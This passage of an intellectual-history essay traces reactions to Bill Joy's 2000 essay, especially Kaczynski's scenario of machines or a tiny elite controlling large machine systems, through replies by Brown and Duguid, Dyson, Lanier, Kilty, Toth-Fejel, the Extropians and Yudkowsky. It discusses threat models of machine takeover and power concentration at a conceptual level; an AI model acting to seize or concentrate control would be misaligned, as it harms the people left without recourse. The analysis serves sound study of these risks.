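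Joy's essay quotes all three paragraphs, more than 500 words, before naming Kaczynski as their author. Joy had already tried this on his friends, handing them Kurzweil's book and watching their reactions when they found the name. In the essay, he called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. Joy's friend David Gelernter was one of the victims, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. But he didn't think that calling Kaczynski a Luddite answered his argument, and he acknowledged "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage."

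Joy limited his remark to "this single passage." Kaczynski's publisher, Feral House, replaced those words with "[Kaczynski's writing]" when it used the remark as an endorsement in Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery*. It also dropped the sentence about murderous actions without marking the omission.

Joy didn't say whether he saw merit in both branches. He described the passage as a vision of unintended consequences and compared it with the overuse of antibiotics, which had produced resistant bacteria, and the use of DDT, which had produced resistant mosquitoes. He explained that any change to a complex system will cascade in ways that are difficult to predict. The comparison fits the machine-control branch, in which nobody decides to give up power, but it only partly fits the elite-control branch. Kaczynski thought the techniques of control would accumulate without any totalitarian intention,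 but a ruthless elite that exterminated everyone else would be doing so deliberately.

Joy next quoted Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's very large robotics research programme, whose book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* he found "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument." Moravec compared human beings to the marsupials of South America. After the isthmus of Panama joined North and South America, placental mammals from the north, with slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems, eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials in a few thousand years. Moravec argued that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving their prices beyond human reach.

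Suppose a family grows its food on a rented acre that is worth $1,000 a year to it, and a robot factory could earn $100,000 a year on the same acre. The factory will offer the landlord far more rent, and the family will lose its farm even if nobody wishes it harm. But if the family owned the acre, it would become rich. In the passage Joy quoted, Moravec wrote about humans as one species competing with another, and he didn't ask which humans would own the land or the robot companies. If some humans owned them, his market would first produce a class of owners much like Kaczynski's elite. The owners would be in danger only later, if the robots stopped working for them.

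Joy then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, the co-founder of a supercomputer company, and showed him the same material. Hillis, who was thinking of humans merging with robots, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Kaczynski would have agreed, but he saw this gradual adjustment as part of the problem.

In the essay, Joy recalls *The White Plague*, a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven insane by the murder of his family, makes and releases a plague that kills selectively. Joy adds in brackets, "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist." Having first presented Kaczynski as the author of a warning, Joy now uses him as an example of what to fear. From this point on, he worries more about what someone like Kaczynski might do than about the elite Kaczynski described.

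Joy's reason was self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, but an engineered organism or a robot may be able to copy itself. If its numbers double every hour, one copy will become more than 16 million in a day. Joy had seen messages replicate out of control in computer networks, which at worst disabled a machine or brought down a network. Physical copies could do much greater damage. He took the extreme case from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a book about nanotechnology that he had first read in the 1980s. Drexler had warned that tiny artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem, and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident could cause it.

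Joy then compared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. To build a nuclear weapon, a state needed, at least for a time, rare materials and closely guarded information. Biological and chemical weapons programmes usually required large-scale activities. Joy argued that small groups or individuals could do comparable harm with the newer technologies, without large facilities or rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. He called this knowledge-enabled mass destruction, and predicted "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals."

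In Kaczynski's elite-control scenario, the masses are helpless because they cannot get hold of the large machines. Joy feared the opposite, that too many people would get hold of dangerous technology. The obvious remedies also conflict. Giving everyone powerful machines would make it harder for an elite to dominate them, but any one of them might be able to start a plague. Restricting the machines to a few trusted institutions would reduce the number of potential attackers but leave the public dependent on those institutions' goodwill. Joy didn't discuss this conflict. He had reasonable grounds for putting the lone attacker first, because a plague could kill billions long before anyone built a machine that could do all human work. But fear of such attackers could also lead to rule by an elite. A single threat from Kaczynski had disrupted air travel, and a government that feared engineered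 plagues could justify much more drastic controls.

### What remained of the elite

The word "elite" occurs five times in the passage Joy quoted and nowhere else in his essay or its notes. "Superfluous" appears once outside the passage, in a note that translates a Michelangelo sonnet about carving stone. Word counts can mislead, because Joy could have discussed rule by the few in other terms, and he came close several times.

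Joy came closest to Kaczynski's concern about an elite when he wrote about genetic engineering. He warned that if people re-engineered themselves into "several separate and unequal species," they would threaten the idea of equality on which democracy rests. This resembles Kaczynski's division between the elite and the people it keeps as domestic animals, except that the inequality comes from genes instead of machines. But Joy gave the idea only a sentence. After some paragraphs on modified crops, he said that his own major concern with genetic engineering was the narrower one that it gives people the power to create a White Plague.

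Joy also noted that a nanotechnological weapon could be selective, affecting only one geographical area or people who were genetically distinct. The ruthless elite of paragraph 174 would need such a weapon to survive the extermination. Joy mentioned military and terrorist uses, then discussed the destruction of the biosphere.

Joy reproduced Moravec's suggestion that governments could tax the robot industries and support people "in high style," perhaps for a long while. Moravec thought that humanity's main job in the twenty-first century would be to keep those industries cooperative by passing laws that required them to be "nice." The tax would meet people's physical needs as well as Kaczynski's good shepherds would, and it would give people a legal claim to the money, but that claim would be good only as long as the government could make the industries pay. Kaczynski's argument about labour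 is a reason to doubt that it could, but Joy called the whole scenario "a textbook dystopia" and didn't examine the tax.

Joy did notice that corporations were doing almost all the work on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century. He objected that financial incentives and competition were making the work go too fast, and that nobody could profit from publicising the dangers. He didn't ask what power the corporations would have if their products worked. Later he quoted Thoreau's line "We do not ride on the railroad; it rides upon us," and asked, "Which is to be master?" He meant humanity or its technologies, which leaves out the people who own the technologies and, like the owners of a railroad, may benefit greatly from them.

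Joy mostly measured harm by the risk of extinction, but he knew that this measure was incomplete. He cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through." Joy complained that both estimates excluded "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction." He didn't say what these were, although permanent life under the shepherds would surely count. When he considered whether people might escape the dangers by colonising space, he did ask who would take responsibility for the majority left behind.

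Near the end of the essay, Joy also came close to Kaczynski's complaint that life under the shepherds would be purposeless. He wrote that people need "meaningful challenges and sufficient scope" to be happy, and he borrowed a Greek definition of happiness as the exercise of vital powers. This resembles a milder form of the power process, but Joy used it to question endless economic growth and the pursuit of immortality. He hoped for a society based on altruism and recommended the Dalai Lama's ethics of compassion and universal responsibility. An elite that took this advice might treat everyone else kindly, but other people would still depend on the elite's goodwill.

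### Relinquishment and its enforcers

Joy wanted people to decide about GNR before the technologies existed, a lesson he drew from the first atomic bomb. The physicists started work because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb, but they continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joy thought the most likely reason was momentum. They had also worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. After the war, the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that states hand over their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations received a version of the plan in June 1946 but never adopted it, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949.

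Joy considered defensive shields and rejected them. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of nanotechnology that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy feared that it would develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere, and he expected similar trouble with shields against robots and engineered organisms. He thought the only realistic choice left was *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

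Joy found an encouraging precedent in the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so a country that develops them creates a new threat to itself. International conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested, because the 1972 convention created no inspection body, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a very large secret weapons programme.

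Joy accepted that relinquishment would need verification, and that this would be harder than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear test releases radioactivity that other countries can measure, and states could keep military work fairly separate from commercial work. But a laboratory that designs a vaccine may look much like one that designs a plague. Joy therefore called for a verification regime similar to the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. Inspectors would check computer networks as well as laboratories, and companies would receive new protection for their intellectual property to persuade them to admit inspectors. Scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at great personal sacrifice. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action.

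He didn't say who would control the inspectors, though such a regime might itself concentrate power. An inspector would need to know a good deal about how to perform a forbidden experiment in order to recognise one. An agency with the right to enter every laboratory and search every network would therefore have both dangerous knowledge and a detailed view of everyone else's work. If the governments behind it kept some of the technology for their own defence, they would have a monopoly, and the inspectors would protect it. Nuclear arms control already has this kind of inequality, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and forbids the weapons to its other members.

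But relinquishment that bound everyone could also prevent rule by an elite. If no government or company had machines that could do all human work, nobody could drift into depending on them or use them to make other people superfluous. Openness would also help, since a government would find it harder to build an army of machines in secret if foreign inspectors and its own scientists could expose it. Whether relinquishment spread or concentrated power would therefore depend largely on whether the strongest states let outsiders inspect their laboratories. Joy gave evidence both ways, noting that the United States had abandoned biological weapons but that the Senate had recently rejected a treaty to ban nuclear tests.

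Kurzweil objected in 2005 that relinquishing whole fields would require a totalitarian government. He argued that nanotechnology results from making everything smaller, and that hundreds of projects with different aims contribute to it, so a government could stop it only by stopping nearly all technical progress. A ban would also drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have most of the expertise. Kurzweil favoured what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, with exceptions for a planetary immune system and for space probes. Above all, he wanted much more spending on defences. He pointed out that people had largely contained computer viruses because many responsible programmers knew how the viruses worked.

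Kurzweil's alternative would also need government surveillance. He expected people to have software running in their bodies and brains by the 2020s, and he thought the authorities would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. He called the potential for abuse obvious and hoped for "a middle road." That power would give a state better means of controlling its citizens than anything in Joy's inspection plan would.

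Joy told Kurzweil in a private e-mail, which Kurzweil reported in the same chapter, that he had never intended to propose relinquishing broad fields of technology. Joy was by then a venture capitalist at Kleiner, Perkins, Caufield & Byers, where he invested in nanotechnology for renewable energy, among other things. He wanted a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology, and he wanted scientists to stop publishing the gene sequences of pathogens on the internet. He hoped scientists would adopt such rules voluntarily and internationally, because governments might impose harsher ones after a catastrophe. These measures would need far fewer inspectors than the plan in his essay. But they covered only self-replicating nanotechnology and pathogens, so companies and governments could still have developed the intelligent machines described in the passage that had first alarmed him.

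## Replies to Joy, 2000 to 2003

Replies to Joy began within days. The science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer wrote one for Canada's *Globe and Mail* on 16 March 2000, which he reprinted in *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015). The next day The Register, a British technology news site, published *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*. The article called the essay a landmark but complained that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the quotation from Kaczynski. It said Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. This was a fair summary, since Joy had dropped the subject of the elite soon after quoting the passage. But the article encouraged readers to regard any interest in the passage as an attempt to embarrass him.

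The Register doubted that a robotic world was possible, and wondered whether someone might one day prove that no machine can be more intelligent than its inventor. Chess, at least, would have to be an exception, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and none of its programmers could have done so. Even if the principle held, machines as intelligent as their inventors could still do nearly everyone's job, and their owners would find them easier to control than more intelligent ones. Such a limit would rule out much of what Joy feared from robots but barely affect the elite-control scenario.

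On Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, one reader discussing Joy's essay that month sorted the dangers into four: complete dependence on machines, robots that crowd people out, people who turn themselves into something no longer human, and a biological or mechanical plague. The reader called dependence "the Unabomber's fear," which left out Kaczynski's warning about control by an elite. Another reader objected to the claim that life would be purposeless under an elite of good shepherds, arguing that with a robot to fix the car, people would have time for music, the arts and the stars. That is a reasonable answer to the theory of the power process, but it assumes that whoever owns the robots will keep letting others use them.

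### Brown and Duguid on tunnel vision

John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox and director of its Palo Alto Research Center, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology there and at Berkeley. Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They wrote that he could see technologies rushing towards society but not the people and organisations that might slow them down. They expanded the argument into a book chapter, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), where they complained that forecasters count "1, 2, 3, . . . one million," as if nothing could go wrong after the first few steps.

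Their main example was nuclear power. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, predicted that uranium-235 would heat and light people's houses, that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power the family car, and that class, privilege, cities and nations would disappear. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about 100. The shortfall was due partly to technical problems and partly to protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and coal and gas producers, none of whom appeared in Langer's forecast.

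Brown and Duguid saw the same thing happening to genetically modified (GM) crops. In the late 1990s the industry had looked unstoppable. Then Europeans put legal and regulatory obstacles in its way, Indian protesters attacked companies that sold the seeds, and an American grain company turned away carloads that might contain traces of StarLink, a modified maize. Licensing StarLink had earned its developer less than $1 million, and the contamination was costing it hundreds of millions.

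Brown and Duguid answered Joy's warning about self-replication with the example of Thomas Malthus, who argued in the 1790s that population tends to double every 25 years while food production rises by a fixed amount. Over two centuries, that would mean 256 times as many people with only nine times as much food. In fact the world's population grew about sixfold, and food production kept pace, because farming improved and families in cities had fewer children. Brown and Duguid argued that artificial replicators would also depend on their surroundings, and that the first ones would be too fragile to survive outside a laboratory. People could therefore limit them by controlling the environment, as sanitary codes had limited disease. This argument is more convincing for nanotechnology than for an engineered virus, because every human body would be a suitable environment for the virus.

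They gave robots less attention. At a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2000, experts collectively gave the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings a zero on a scale from zero to five. Brown and Duguid thought that machines lacked the social life through which people learn to speak and judge, and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's command of language. This part of the reply has dated badly, because computers have since learned to converse fluently from text that people wrote.

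Brown and Duguid wanted new institutions rather than the relinquishment Joy proposed. They borrowed an example from the political scientist Robert Putnam. In the late nineteenth century, Americans faced new industries, mass migration and corrupt, badly built cities, and they responded by passing antitrust laws and founding organisations such as the American Federation of Labor, the League of Women Voters and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. The atomic age likewise led to the Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Brown and Duguid also thought that prophets of doom can help to prove themselves wrong, because their warnings prompt people to act.

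### Institutions and the elite

Neither version of the reply discusses rule by an elite. The longer one mentions Kaczynski only in a note, as an example of someone who cut himself off from social networks and became dangerous, "though hardly to society as a whole." The charge of tunnel vision applies to paragraph 174 at least as well as to Joy's essay, because FC did not mention courts, legislatures or newspapers in moving from machines that do all the work to an elite that can do whatever it likes.

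It is harder to say whether the same pressures would restrain such an elite. GM companies gave way because they needed customers, and electricity companies needed sites and permits. An elite whose machines supplied everything it wanted would need no customers, and if it also controlled the police, it could build without anyone else's permission. Nuclear weapons may therefore be a better comparison than nuclear power, because no consumer has to buy them. They too provoked large protests and several treaties, but the world's stockpile still grew to roughly 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Even the restraint on GM crops weakened, and farmers planted them on more than three times as much land in 2019 as in 2001.

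The history of the Atomic Energy Commission supports both sides. Congress had told the commission to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and critics complained that it favoured the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. So an institution can become too close to the people it is supposed to restrain, and a stronger institution can correct that. But this correction depended on Congress still having power over the industry. Brown and Duguid's argument gives good reason to expect resistance while an elite is gaining control of the machines, but much less reason to expect that the elite will be removed afterwards.

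Brown and Duguid's account of Malthus is closer to the elite-control scenario than they seem to have noticed. They said he wanted to make life so unbearable for the poor that they would stop having children, and that his forecast helped justify the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. FC's humane elite would also lower the birth rate of people it considered a burden. Brown and Duguid blamed Malthus's bad extrapolation and warned that exaggerated fears could make civil liberties look like a luxury. But the extrapolation did the poor more harm because they had no vote in the Parliament that acted on it.

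### Debates about robots and relinquishment

On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, brought Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and several others to Stanford to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, the speakers differed mainly over how soon intelligent machines would arrive and how dangerous self-replicating ones would be. Nobody on the panel thought such machines impossible, but Hofstadter admitted he had included no serious naysayers. His question was about robots replacing humanity as a whole, so it did not cover which people would own the robots.

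Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, was one of the naysayers Hofstadter could have invited. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, he said that none of the predictions made by Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because he did not expect society to invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. A few companies have since spent far more than that on AI without first getting public agreement. Their spending counts against Reddy's forecast and shows that public reluctance may not slow a technology that a few rich investors want.

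The British writer James Woudhuysen, who addressed designers and manufacturers, thought Joy's thesis was the danger, not the technologies. *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* (Woudhuysen, 2000) noted that Joy had seen merit in Kaczynski's reasoning, but it quoted only the part about drifting into dependence on machines. Woudhuysen asked whether people were sleepwalking towards totalitarian rule, as Germans had in the early 1930s, and immediately explained that he meant dependence on machines, not fascism. He replied that people had been growing more dependent on machines since ancient times, and that this was a good thing.

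Woudhuysen also argued that labour was already a small and shrinking part of factory costs, so replacing workers with machines would not make goods much cheaper, and that each new round of automation needed more investment than the last. This is a useful objection to the idea that machines will soon make everything for almost nothing. But it does little to ease the worry about elite control, because the more machines cost, the fewer people will be able to own them.

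In *We Are Not E-Beings*, published in the Catholic weekly *Our Sunday Visitor*, Scott (2000) focused on Joy's remedies, objecting that Joy wanted to fix technology with an ethical "patch" when people needed a religious conversion. Scott mentioned that individuals and businesses, rather than states, owned the technologies, but he worried about what terrorists might do with them, not about the power of the businesses. Messerly (2003) called Joy's futurism pessimistic in the subtitle of *I'm glad the future doesn't need us*.

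The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001. Joy argued an extreme case for precaution, and the organisers asked Dyson to argue an extreme case for liberty to make the debate interesting. Dyson published his account two years later in *The New York Review of Books*, in a review of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's thriller about runaway nanorobots. By then Joy had proposed first steps in the *Washington Post*, including an oath for scientists, an international body to examine new technologies, and strict liability that would force companies to insure against the harm they might cause. Dyson accepted that the dangers were real, but he described Joy's plan to control knowledge as censorship.

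Dyson argued that biologists had already shown a better way. After they learned to splice genes in the 1970s, two of them, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg, called for a moratorium. Biologists everywhere stopped the experiments for ten months, held two international conferences, and agreed on rules that banned the most dangerous work and required containment for the rest. Dyson wrote that no serious health hazard had followed in twenty-five years. He also explained how the United States abandoned biological weapons in 1969. The biologist Matthew Meselson convinced Henry Kissinger, who happened to be his neighbour and friend, and Kissinger convinced President Nixon. Dyson presented this as a success for responsible scientists. It was, but the decision rested with three men, and the public was lucky that they chose well.

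Dyson drew his case against censorship from John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), which asked Parliament to let printers publish without a licence and to punish harmful books "thereafter," once they had done some damage. Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment." The comparison is less frivolous than it sounds, because, as he acknowledged, seventeenth-century religious doctrines had killed many people. But a government can't punish a plague the way it can punish a book. Milton's rule also works poorly against an elite, because the state has to be stronger than the offender to punish it, and a company or faction that controlled all the large machines might be beyond the reach of any court. Still, Dyson's insistence on considering the loss of freedom is a good argument against giving Joy's inspectors too much power.

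### Two answers to the passage

Less prominent writers dealt with Kaczynski's passage more directly. In *Bill Joy's Fears* (2000), published on the web, Kevin Kilty went through it premise by premise. He thought it was too late to worry about dependence on machines, because the earth could not support anything like its present population without technology, but he didn't find this dependence much of a burden. He replied "Maybe" to the premise that an elite would control the large machines. He expected politicians to insist on belonging to any such elite, and pointed out that they got their power from voters, however ignorant and superstitious.

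Kilty answered the premise about superfluous masses in much the same way. Even if people produced nothing, he thought, there would always be an Al Gore who promised to fight for them, unless somebody found a way to undermine politics itself. But the premise about "improved techniques" of control supposes exactly that. An election result binds politicians only while soldiers and officials enforce it, and an elite with obedient machines would need neither. Kilty recognized that his argument depended on politics continuing to work, but he gave no reason to think it would.

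Finally, Kilty denied that an elite could do without everyone else. He wrote that the modern world economy appeared to need "every warm body," and noted that the most technological economy on earth was having trouble finding enough workers. Like Kurzweil's employment figures, this describes an economy that still needs people. Kilty was more persuasive on Joy's fear that people might re-engineer themselves into unequal species. He said the real problem would then be how to share political power, which societies already struggled to do among ethnic and religious groups.

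Tihamer Toth-Fejel, an engineer who had known Eric Drexler since the 1970s, took the elite more seriously than Kilty did. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) reprinted Joy's whole essay with his own comments between the paragraphs. He mocked the idea that new techniques would give an elite more control, citing the internet as a counterexample, and said that technical elites reach their position through study and hard work. He compared the description of the masses as "superfluous" to the Nazis' talk of "useless mouths." He wrote that every human being is worth more than the entire physical universe. He also argued that Joy had no defence against Kaczynski's logic because Joy, too, measured people by what they did.

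This argument has some force as moral philosophy, but it rests on a misreading of the passage. Kaczynski was predicting how an elite would regard people, not endorsing that view. The historical comparison supports his prediction, because the Nazis' victims had the same worth as anyone else and were killed anyway. But Hitler suspended the gassing programme in August 1941, after a Catholic bishop preached against the murder of disabled patients, though killings by other methods continued. Moral beliefs can therefore restrain a regime that needs public support, as Hitler's did during the war, but a regime that relied on machines would have less reason to heed them.

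Toth-Fejel's reply to the good shepherds scenario was stronger. He asked who would decide which hobbies were wholesome, and how anyone could "treat" curiosity or a yearning for love. He saw no reason for life to be purposeless when there was a galaxy to settle and billions of people to love. He added that people have inalienable rights because they exist, whether or not they are useful. Kaczynski's elite could accept these arguments and still ignore them, because nobody else in the passage has the means to enforce a right.

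### Lanier's ultra-rich

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, came closer than the other critics to sharing Kaczynski's worry about an elite, though he did not cite him. *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000) attacked colleagues who believed that people were only patterns of information and that computers might overwhelm them by about 2020. Lanier described Joy's fears as two versions of "the Terror." In one, supermachines displace humanity, and in the other a madman uses cheap biotechnology to start an epidemic. In Lanier's own version, the richest people become so different from the rest that they are practically another species.

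His argument begins with bad software. Computers were doubling in speed about every year and a half, but the problems people gave them often grew faster, and large programs broke easily. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had taken an hour to index his files. His new laptop was far faster but held so much more that the indexing had to run overnight. He therefore did not expect computers to become superintelligent engineers, and instead imagined "a planet of helpdesks," where almost everyone would be busy looking after computers.

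Lanier thought efficient markets would let people make in months fortunes that had once taken decades. Biotechnology would offer the rich cleverer children and perhaps near-immortality. He expected such treatments to remain expensive because altering a body safely is partly a software problem, and he thought the rich might even keep them secret. Kurzweil tried to answer this worry by predicting that prices would fall.

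Lanier kept an elite but removed the superfluous masses. Ordinary people are safer in his future than in paragraph 174 because the immortal billionaires depend on them as helpdesk workers. His scenario is closer to paragraph 175, in which computer scientists fail to build intelligent machines and the elite still needs skilled labour. But it depends on software staying bad. AI systems now write a good deal of working software. If they learn to maintain it as well, the helpdesk jobs will disappear while the rich keep their advantages, and the result will look much more like paragraph 174.

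Lanier also objected to the idea that machines could take control by themselves. He saw no difference between machine autonomy and "the abdication of human responsibility." He pointed out that Americans borrowed money they didn't need because simple credit-rating programs rewarded them for it. People had not lost power to the programs and could have changed the rules. He thought humans would remain in control of nanobots too, "for better or for worse," so it matters which humans have that control.

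The American Prospect identified the villain of Lanier's essay as the "technological elite," meaning the inner circle of people who held the beliefs he attacked. Lanier feared that they would build those beliefs into the software that runs society. That would give them great influence, but not the exclusive control of large machines that Kaczynski described.

The table lists only some of the replies, and it leaves out Kurzweil's and those on the Extropians mailing list. Of the critics in it, only Kilty and Toth-Fejel directly answered Kaczynski's account of the elite, and both were much less well known than Dyson or Brown.

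| Author | Date | Main claim answered | Elite-control branch addressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Register | 17 March 2000 | Robots may escape human control | No |
| Brown and Duguid | April 2000, expanded 2001 | Nothing can slow the technologies | No, but their case for institutions bears on it |
| Scott | 16 April 2000 | A new ethics can contain the danger | No |
| Toth-Fejel | 20 May 2000 | People without work are superfluous | Yes, rejected on moral grounds |
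| Kilty | 2000 | Each premise of the passage | Yes, "Maybe," with voters as the safeguard |
| Lanier | 2000 | Machines will become autonomous | Not Kaczynski's version, but he feared a similar elite |
| Woudhuysen | Winter 2000 | People should limit research | No, he quoted only the machine-control branch |
| Dyson, in The New York Review of Books | Debate 2001, published 2003 | People should relinquish dangerous knowledge | No |

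## Early writing on AI risk, 2000 to 2014

In 2000 hardly anyone studied the dangers of AI for a living. Transhumanists, who hope to extend human life and abilities through technology, discussed them most, and some later founded the field now called AI safety. If Kaczynski's account of the elite entered that field, it most likely did so through them. To help show whether it did, this section records whether each work cites Joy, cites or quotes Kaczynski, or discusses control of AI by a few people. For works that discuss such control, it also records whether they credit either man for the idea.

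### The Extropians discuss Joy

The Extropians were a group of transhumanists centred in California. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, wrote that they wanted to develop every kind of technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. They were bound to dislike relinquishment, but given their hostility to government, they might also have been interested in a warning about a ruling elite.

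Their mailing list began discussing Joy's essay as soon as the magazine went on sale. On 13 March Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, praised it as thoughtful and informed, and warned the list that most people would probably share Joy's wish to prevent the end of humanity. Smith summarised the danger as the misuse of new technologies by small groups and individuals, and mentioned neither Kaczynski nor the elite. In *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a member who hadn't yet read the essay replied that humanity might change beyond recognition without anything terrible having happened. The member cited Moravec's view that robots are our "Mind Children," so being succeeded by them would be no more tragic than being succeeded by our biological children. This reply treated the dispute as one between humanity and its successors, and didn't address divisions among humans.

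Late that evening Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, described Joy as sympathising with Kaczynski's ideas if not his methods, and found it "a little sad" to see such an attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. About an hour later the cryptographer Hal Finney replied in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* (Finney, 2000), complaining that on robotics Joy offered only a quotation from Moravec. Finney overlooked the longer quotation from Kaczynski just before it.

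Finney's objection to Moravec does bear on Kaczynski, though. He appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 shirts or 50 chairs in an hour, and a person can make ten shirts or one chair. To make a chair, the machine gives up two shirts and the person gives up ten. If chairs trade for four shirts each, the person and the machine's owner both gain when the machine makes chairs, the person makes shirts, and they trade. So the person still has something to sell and isn't quite superfluous. But the person makes only a tenth as many shirts in an hour as the machine could. If machines are plentiful and cost 50 cents an hour, nobody will pay the person more than five cents, so comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living.

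Several members discussed whether Joy should have agreed with a murderer at all. Replying in the same thread, Hanson (2000), an economist at George Mason University, dismissed the essay as a sermon. But he found it curious that people were shocked to agree with Kaczynski about anything, and asked, "Why must a person who does evil things be wrong about everything?" Dan Fabulich objected that the beliefs Kaczynski shared with Joy, unlike his belief that the sun would rise, had helped cause the bombings.

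Finney sided with Fabulich and went further in a second post, writing that Joy wanted a surveillance state far larger than any in history, and that halting economic growth would kill far more people than Kaczynski had. "Next to Bill Joy, Kaczynski was a piker," he concluded. In June, after reading an article about Kaczynski in *The Atlantic Monthly*, Finney argued that anyone who thinks technology is harmful must eventually resort to force, because technology is too attractive for persuasion to work. He worried that power would be concentrated among the people trying to stop the machines, rather than among their owners.

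The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a more careful version of this point in *Wired*'s July issue, which gave about ten pages to replies from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) quoted him to the list as saying that relinquishing a technology is probably bad if the enforcers would have to keep it. Joy's inspection plan had left open the possibility that they would.

Other members feared extinction or thought nobody was in control. Zero Powers (2000), also in the thread, shared Joy's concern and compared Kurzweil's estimate of humanity's chances to a coin toss, with immortality and unlimited wealth on one side and "global sterilization" on the other. Clements (2000) called the essay a watershed but thought Joy had missed the power of technological ideas to spread themselves, with "no one" in control of them. Clements's view is much closer to Kaczynski's general view of technology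 than to the elite control described in paragraph 174.

At least one exchange discussed the elite directly. On 19 March, Lorrey (2000), in *Re: Why the future needs everyone!*, quoted Brent Allsop, who thought the line about a "tiny elite" controlling large systems of machines was completely wrong and the first big clue that Joy was badly mistaken. Brian Atkins disagreed, because corporations and other large "elite" groups already had far more computing power than ordinary people. Lorrey added only that Joy, who was 45, had reached his dotage.

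Kaczynski wrote the line, but Allsop attributed it to Joy. Readers could meet Kaczynski's argument in *Wired*, argue about it and pass it on under Joy's name, which makes the idea harder to trace. Atkins's public reply defended part of Kaczynski's premise, though he may or may not have known whose it was. Later that year, Atkins helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, one of the first organisations devoted to the dangers of AI.

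The Extropians mostly remembered Joy as an opponent. Their leader, Max More (2000), reported that Joy and others were arguing on a private *Wired* mailing list, where the writer Charles Platt had criticised the magazine for publishing the essay. In May, More replied with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which accused Joy of ignorance of earlier work on future technologies. *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* (Angelica, 2001) reported that the movement announced a coalition a year later to fight opponents of technology "from Bill Joy to Greenpeace."

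### Yudkowsky and whose wishes an AI should serve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute with Atkins and his wife, Sabine, took Joy's warnings more seriously than most Extropians did. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the list that the threats were "more or less real" and that only Joy's remedies were unworkable. Replying to Joy's remark about the perfection of extreme evil, he agreed that evil advances along with technology.

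Members of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran, saw a summary of Joy's argument before the essay appeared online. A message from Greg A (2000), who ran a small software company, reproduced Joel Garreau's article from *The Washington Post* of 12 March. Garreau reported that Joy was horrified to find himself agreeing with Kaczynski's argument that advanced technology threatens the human species. He also quoted Joy's fear of "rogue individuals." A reader who relied on Garreau would have known that Kaczynski was a source for the essay, but not that Kaczynski had written about an elite.

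Yudkowsky's remedy was to build a benevolent machine. In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asks whether an artificial mind would help or harm the world. He promises a design for one that would be "Friendly," his term for benevolent, and an analysis of how AI psychology is likely to differ from human psychology. But a machine's benevolence can't be entirely separated from its makers' politics, because somebody has to decide what counts as benevolent.

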